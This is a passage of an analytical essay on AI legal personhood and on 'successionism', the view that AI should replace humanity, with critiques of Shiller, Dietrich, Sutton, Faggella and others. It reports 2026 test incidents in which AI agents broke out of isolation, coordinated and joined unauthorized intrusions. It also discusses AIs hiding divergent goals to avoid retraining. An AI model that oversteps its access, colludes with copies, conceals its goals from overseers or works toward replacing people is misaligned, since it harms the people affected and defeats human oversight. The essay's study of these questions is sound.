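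*Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests that when an AI shows signs of disagreeing with its makers, people could grant the independence it asks for and gradually bring it into the legal system, rather than confine it more tightly. It concedes that this looks risky and would be unpopular. But the policy would at least give an AI a reason to reveal that its goals differ from ours, since an AI that admitted this now would probably be retrained.

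### Break-ins during tests in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence of how law-abiding present AI systems are. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, and they broke into the company's real systems without authorization. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July, the Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed similar intrusions by its own models into three organisations. Anthropic had set up those tests wrongly, so some of the fault was human. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic case in September.

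These systems were not superintelligent, and people discovered what they had done, so the incidents are little direct evidence of what a far stronger machine would do or whether anybody could stop it. They do show that capable systems may break into other people's property during a task. That is a problem even for the first of Hanson's two eras, before robots far outstrip people.

Salib and Goldstein's remedy assumes an AI that plans far ahead and cares about its future income. METR's account of these agents' motives suggests that they cared mainly about the test, and an agent that cares only about its current task may not be swayed by the prospect of 1,667 later bargains. These cases do not show whether the remedy works, however, because the agents owned nothing that a court could take away.

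The attack also counts against Grace's expectation that conspirators would fear exposure by those they approached, since more than half of these agents joined in. Agents built on the same model may think alike, so one that is willing to break a rule can expect the others to be willing too. Salib and Goldstein remark that copies with identical goals may be best described as a single decision-maker. If so, copies would not restrain one another as separate machines might.

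### The legal position

No court could try the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Under current law, Salib and Goldstein write, AI systems have neither legal rights nor legal duties, so any liability falls on people and companies. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested part of this rule by seeking copyright in a picture and naming his AI system as its author. A federal appeals court ruled in March 2025 that American copyright law requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal a year later. The appeals court was interpreting one statute and did not decide whether an AI could ever be a legal person.

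Some American legislatures have tried to settle that question in advance. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property or managing companies, nearly the opposite of Salib and Goldstein's proposal. The European Parliament asked the European Commission in 2017 to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots, but the Commission never proposed one.

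Such laws may not be enough to keep property out of an AI's control. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that a person could set up an American limited liability company, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving the company without members. The company could still own property, make contracts and sue. If Bayern is right, an AI could obtain most of the rights in the package before any legislature voted to grant them. Company law would not forbid it from copying or improving itself.

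## AI as humanity's successor: from Moravec's Mind Children to the successionists of 2025 and 2026

Legal rights would let AI systems live beside people, but some writers think AI systems should eventually replace people, a view called successionism. Many successionists rely on Hanson's 2012 comparison of machines to descendants, which he made to show that people already know how to deal with them through savings, contracts and law. Successionists argue from the same comparison that humanity should step aside, as good parents eventually do.

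### Moravec's ageing parents

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the comparison before Hanson did, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected machines to match humans within a century and then far surpass them. People would benefit from the machines' work for a time, but the machines would then leave to seek their own fortunes, as grown children do, and humanity, their ageing parent, would fade away. He thought little need be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us, perhaps down to the workings of individual minds.

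In his later book *Robot* (1999), Moravec accepted that the machines might displace us altogether. He was "not as alarmed as many" because he saw them as "ourselves in more potent form" (quoted in Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, 2025). He advised people to give the machines every advantage and to bow out once humans could no longer contribute. He thought people could probably first arrange a comfortable retirement by building tame machines to support them for a while.

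Much of Hanson's picture, including the pension, is already in Moravec, from whom he took the title of his second Quillette essay. But Moravec was mainly offering consolation for displacement by machines, which he considered nearly certain. Thinking of the machines as our children may help if we can't stop them from displacing us. People who could still prevent it would need a reason to let it happen, and Moravec gave them little beyond the comparison.

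### Dietrich and the duty to be better

Eric Dietrich, a philosopher at Binghamton University, tried to supply a reason. Dietrich, in *Homo sapiens 2.0*, argues as follows:

1. Morality requires us to become more moral, because we still do horrible things to one another and to animals every day.
2. We can't improve much further. Evolution gave us strong preferences for our kin, for our own group and for mating, and these lead to child abuse, racism and rape.
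3. Human-level intelligence is worth preserving, as are art and science.
4. We could build machines that have this intelligence, and sympathy for others, without our evolutionary past.
5. So we should build them and then usher in our own extinction.

Dietrich thinks sympathy is easier to build into machines than it sounds. He argues that people are conscious machines made of meat, so any machine with human-level intelligence would almost certainly be conscious too. In his account, a child becomes moral by learning that other people are real and matter as much as she does, a step he calls the Copernican turn. A machine that took this step would extend it to everyone at once, and would see that slavery is wrong as soon as it considered the idea. Dietrich concludes that such machines wouldn't kill us.

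The fourth step is much weaker than he suggests. One kind of intelligent machine is conscious, but that doesn't show that every kind would be. Knowing that others have feelings also doesn't make someone care about them, and Dietrich himself remarks that there are many intelligent evil people. Slavery, his own example, also weakens the second step. Whole societies thought it decent 150 years ago, and every country has since outlawed it, although people still practise it. Human genes have hardly changed since then, so any limit they place on our morals must lie beyond where society stood in the 1860s.

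Even if the first step is true, the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A man with a duty to control his temper can't fulfil it by finding a calmer man to take his place. The world might be better with the calmer man in it, but that is a claim about the outcome and needs a different argument.

### Shiller's premises

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, which the journal *Bioethics* published in 2017, gives that argument. It comes to seven steps:

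1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose. They could be conscious, fall in love and feel great joy.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the traits that spoil human lives, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
3. So artificial beings could have much better lives than ours.
4. Land, energy and effort are limited, and they would do more good supporting these beings than supporting us.
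5. If a comparatively low cost to us would make later generations much better off, we should pay it, even if different beings then come to exist.
6. Humanity could die out in relative comfort, for example if each generation were much smaller than the last.
7. So once such beings are possible, we should engineer our own extinction and give them our resources.

Shiller assumes the first two steps and defends at length the fifth, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. It concerns an old puzzle about future people. Large policies affect who meets whom and when, and so which people will ever exist. If we overheat the planet, the people of 2200 can't complain that we made them worse off, because with a cleaner policy other people would have existed instead. Most of us still think it wrong to enrich ourselves by leaving them an overheated planet. Shiller argues that anyone who agrees should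 accept his principle too. Neither choice makes any particular future person worse off, so the rule against harm can only be a rule against picking the future with less well-being. It is then hard to see why we may turn down the future with more. He adds that most big decisions do both good and harm in the far future, so a rule that gave no weight to the good would forbid nearly all of them.

He also draws on the philosopher Julian Savulescu's 2001 principle that parents who can choose among possible children should pick the one they expect to have the best life. The comparison with children matters to the argument because it turns replacing a species into a decision about what sort of children to have.

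Shiller considers three objections. The first is that our flaws give life its depth. He replies that makers could give artificial beings whatever flaws turn out to be good for someone, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right ones. The second is that we could improve human beings instead. He replies that starting afresh will probably be easier and that human bodies will always need a great deal of farmland. The third is that people add valuable variety to the world. He thinks artificial beings could be more varied still, and that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

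His conclusion is milder than its wording suggests. He rules out force and suicide, would not bar anyone from having children, and leaves open whether replacement is an obligation or only "the good and decent thing". He also accepts that readers may take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

The fifth step looks worse when applied between groups of humans. Suppose the people of one country live much better lives than their neighbours and use fewer resources. The principle seems to imply that the neighbours should stop having children so that the happier people can settle their land. Hardly anyone would accept this, even without force. Shiller warns that attachment to our own species resembles bias in favour of our own race, but here that attachment protects a people whom the principle would phase out. He could answer that helping the neighbours live better would take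 fewer resources than replacing them. That is usually true, but it makes their survival depend on how many resources the help would take.

A "comparatively low cost" could also be a large loss for the last humans. Suppose replacement took away half the value of life for each of today's eight billion people, and each later generation had eight billion artificial beings whose lives were better than human lives by that same amount. The gain would equal the loss after one generation and would be a hundred times as large after a hundred. The comparison alone therefore doesn't guarantee the last humans the relative comfort that Shiller takes the phrase to require.

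How comfortable the last humans would be is also uncertain. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagined people who would live out their normal lives but knew that humanity would end soon afterwards. He thought much of what they did, from cancer research to art, would lose its point. Shiller expects the last humans to have the company of their artificial progeny. Whether that would comfort them depends on whether they would see these beings as carrying on what they had started, so how bad replacement would be depends on how good the comparison with descendants is.

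### Christiano's good successors

In "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" (2018), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, asked which successors would be acceptable. By "unaligned" he meant an AI that isn't trying to do what its makers want. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor must be worth at least nine tenths as much as aligned AI. He thought that which AIs qualify might be the most important question in moral philosophy, partly because it was urgent and so few people had worked on it.

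Christiano did not accept that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they do, an intuition he thought many people shared. Matthew Barnett quotes his description of this intuition in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. Christiano suspected that it came from comparing AI systems with children. He thought comparing them with corporations would be just as accurate, though he considered both comparisons crude. He thought someone who imagines robot children making strange art among the stars should also imagine an automated soft-drinks company out there, pursuing something like profit.

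He also separated whether an AI deserves moral consideration from whether it would make a good successor. *thinking about morally valuable unaligned ai*, a later discussion of the post, notes that he found the connection between the two questions subtle. Most people think a cow's suffering matters without concluding that cows should run the world. Similarly, a successionist who proved that a machine was conscious would have shown that we shouldn't mistreat it, but would still have to show that it should inherit the Earth.

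Christiano's one worked example was deliberately far-fetched. People simulate the evolution of life until a civilisation appears, then show it the real world and hand over control. He appealed to a version of the golden rule, because if we were the simulated civilisation, we would want the people outside to do this for us. Commenters worked out that people should hand over control only to a civilisation that would have done the same, which is very hard to predict without running the whole simulation. Christiano still preferred aligned AI to any such successor, because aligned AI would give people time to work out what they value, and they could still hand over control later.

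Barnett is more relaxed. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he expects even unaligned AIs to be conscious and to pick up human moral concepts from the human data they train on. He would admit them to the legal system and grant them "some control of the future", as he would human children. The comparison is fair, but it supports less than succession, because children share the future with everybody else's children.

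### Sutton and the claim that nobody can stop it

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on training machines by reward, has argued for succession in public talks since 2023. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity, and people don't agree about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
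3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concluded that power will inevitably pass to AI systems or to people enhanced by AI. He encouraged listeners to feel good about it and said we can choose whether to regard the machines as offspring to be proud of. Kulveit quotes him saying that we guide and teach children, but that "ultimately, they grow into their own beings".

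The first step is true but proves less than Sutton needs. Without a world government, countries agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and most countries that tested nuclear weapons have stopped. AI would be harder to restrain because it is so profitable. But even a sound argument that succession will happen wouldn't show that it is good. Death is inevitable too, and we still pay doctors to postpone it. And if pride in the machines is a choice, as Sutton says, it isn't evidence that they deserve it.

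Effective accelerationism, a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022, gives a cosmic version of the same argument. According to Verdon, the laws of thermodynamics favour futures in which matter captures more and more energy, and people should help this along. But capturing energy doesn't make a process worth helping, since a forest fire does that too. And if the universe favours such futures anyway, human help is hardly necessary. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, a digest of a press article from October 2025, includes the charge that industry figures who don't mind AI displacing humanity are really saying that might makes right. That seems fair to people who argue from inevitability, but it isn't fair to Shiller, who would reject a powerful successor that was miserable.

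### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher who hosts the podcast *The Trajectory*, would accept only what he calls a worthy successor. He defines this as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. Above all, he thinks it must be conscious and must keep creating new abilities and new forms of value. He calls the second trait autopoiesis, a term from biology for the way living things make themselves.

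In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel, who attended, described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compared consciousness to a flame that humanity carries like a torch. He asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry it if AI could take it much further and produce kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine. The audience applauded loudly. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told them he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

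Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that people should merge with AI and let it direct its own evolution, though only a select group of humans would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company said it was all right if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on. Hanson had made much the same point about culture in 2023 as a reason not to fear AI systems, whereas the researcher used it to accept that everyone might die.

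Samuel calls successionism highly influential and notes that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, as did people from think tanks that shape American policy. But attending doesn't imply agreement, as Carson's presence shows, and some guests wanted to enhance humans, not replace them. Her better evidence is that a few prominent people have said similar things. In 2015 the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of being a "speciesist" for siding with humans against digital minds.

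### What a successor would have to be like

Scott Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), describes two futures that might put him on opposite sides of the dispute over AI succession. In the happy one, robots and cyborgs who resemble us settle the galaxy, make art and remember us fondly, while humans stay on Earth or die out gently. In the other, a machine without consciousness kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He expects something in between by default, and whether he could accept it depends on the details.

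He would want to know whether the AIs were conscious. Human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and current AI systems have nothing like them. He would also want the AIs to be distinct individuals, though many copies of one model might behave more like a hive mind than a nation. He would want them to care about art and philosophy for their own sake, too. An AI built to make paperclips will study physics because it helps with that task, but music may be an accident of how human brains developed, and a machine built for one purpose might have no use for it.

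Chalmers hoped that people could avoid both replacement and inferiority by becoming superintelligent themselves. Alexander doubts it, because people have never merged with their swords or laptops, even where surgery made it possible. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander thinks any similar period for AI in general will end before anyone knows how to merge a mind with a machine.

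Even if the AIs met all of Alexander's conditions, he would still have one objection. He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill us and take the Earth. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. He bets that even Page would want humanity to fight them off. Calling that prejudice, he argues, would be as strange as calling a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people. He concludes that the rights to life, liberty and property matter more here than who is superior. He would be most willing to accept AIs that didn't replace us by force.

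Samuel objects to ranking species from a cosmic standpoint. She says value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". This is a good reply to anyone who tells people to be content to die for something better. But it doesn't show that successors would lack value, because conscious machines would be valuable to themselves. Chalmers said in 2010 that replacement might be bad for us and still good from a neutral standpoint.

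She also thinks her own side has not answered the successionists' best question, which is how far we should let technology change us. Humanists usually reply that we should use technology to cure disease but not to alter the species, and she cites Pope Leo's recent encyclical as an example. She finds this inadequate because humans have always been changing; farming, for example, reshaped our jaws. She wants a new humanism that can distinguish changes worth making from those we should refuse. That seems a better way to frame the problem than as a choice between keeping humanity unchanged and ending it.

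### Why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks successionism is false and dangerous. In October 2025 he asked why people might come to believe it, whether or not it is true. He starts from the discomfort of people who build AI. They know the arguments that AI might end in disaster, but they are helping to speed it up and want to think of themselves as good. They may also be sad about becoming obsolete, afraid of extinction and anxious not to be on the losing side of history, and they have grown up believing that technology makes life better.

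Successionism relieves all of this at once, because it makes the builder a hero, puts her on the winning side and gives the story a happy ending. People can assemble it from familiar ideas, including disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against prejudice, faith in progress and the thought that AIs are our children. He adds that chatbots may spread milder versions, because a chatbot that persuades users it is conscious gains their protection.

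According to Kulveit, the pull should be strongest among the people closest to AI development, and the guest list in New York fits that. But those people have also spent the most time thinking about AI, so their attendance doesn't show whether discomfort or argument persuaded them. One could explain away the fear of AI the same way, since it may be flattering to know a terrible secret that others ignore. Kulveit mostly offers his account as a warning, and it is a sensible one. Someone who feels sudden relief on hearing that it would be noble for AI to replace us has a reason to check the argument again.

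He pursued the theme in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, which argues that cultural evolution running on AI itself threatens our existence. In 1856 and 1857 many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle because a young prophet had promised that this would bring back the dead and drive out the British. Tens of thousands starved. A belief that ruins its believers usually stops spreading, because they abandon it or die. If AI systems could hold and pass on beliefs without us, an idea fatal to humans might keep spreading.

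### Hanson's successor

Faggella interviewed Hanson for his series on worthy successors. According to the summary in The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Hanson warned that humanity is losing the capacities that once kept civilisations robust. He thinks that unless people change course radically, the present world order will probably collapse and a more adaptive one will replace it.

Faggella's worthy successor is one we would gladly choose, whereas Hanson's claim is about what any successor will need in order to last. Hanson's successor might not be a machine, since his account of cultural drift ends with insular religious groups taking over. He would welcome AI descendants, but he doesn't tell people to have fewer children or hand over power. His proposals since 2012 have been about how humans can keep their property and live safely among stronger minds.

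Hanson also has reason to distrust Faggella's project. To make sure that only a worthy successor took over, somebody would have to judge the candidates and stop the unworthy ones, which would take the kind of central control over future values that Hanson called totalitarian in 2012. Faggella is closer here to Muehlhauser and Salamon, who also wanted people to get the first powerful machines right, though they hoped the machines would protect us.

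Hanson's standard also has a weakness, because it counts anything that survives as adaptive and so gives us no basis for preferring one successor over another. His 2026 preference for descendants who inherit more of our features partly solves this problem, since an AI that outlasted us but kept almost none of those features would then be a poor heir.

### Choosing for everybody

Children replace their parents in every generation without wronging them, but it doesn't follow that anyone may arrange for AI systems to replace humanity, even if those systems are our descendants and better than we are.

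The people of 2000 replaced the people of 1900 as the older people grew old and each couple made its own decisions about children, without anyone deciding for everyone that this should happen. A company that builds humanity's successor would be making that decision for everyone's children. A man may leave his own house to a charity instead of his daughter, but not his neighbour's. Savulescu's principle is about parents choosing among their own possible children, so when Shiller extends it to "us as a species" he needs to explain who may choose for the species.

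Shiller tries to avoid the difficulty by relying on voluntary action, but that would lead to extinction only if everybody volunteered. If 999 people in every thousand had no children and the other eight million doubled in number every twenty years, as the Amish do, the population would be back to eight billion in about two centuries. Keeping Shiller's promise not to use force would therefore probably leave humans and AIs living side by side, the situation Hanson's contracts were meant to manage.

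Kulveit thinks most people want their own children to inherit the future, so in practice successionists would have to use force or trickery. He cites no survey, but few readers will doubt this. He also argues that people today have no right to decide on extinction for everyone who might live later, and that extinction would betray the ancestors who struggled to get us here. These two arguments are weaker, because people who never exist can't have a complaint against us, and we don't usually let our ancestors' wishes settle what we do. The objection is strongest on behalf of people now alive, who would lose something without having agreed to it.

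It also applies to many people who don't want to see humanity replaced. A company that builds a machine it can't control takes the same risk on everyone's behalf, whatever its staff believe. Someone who wanted to ban such machines would also be deciding for everyone, including people who might die waiting for cures that AI could bring. Unlike extinction, though, a ban can be reversed by a later generation, as Christiano's argument for keeping options open implies.

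A milder proposal would keep people and hand over only decisions. Writing for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that we should give AIs most high-stakes decisions once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. Judging by the 2026 tests of their preferences, today's models would not be coherent enough. The blogger also wants the AIs' values to change as they reflect, so that our own mistakes are not locked in forever. But an AI that reflected freely might come to agree with Shiller. To rule that out, people would have to keep a veto over their own replacement, and that veto would work only as far as the AIs were willing to respect it.
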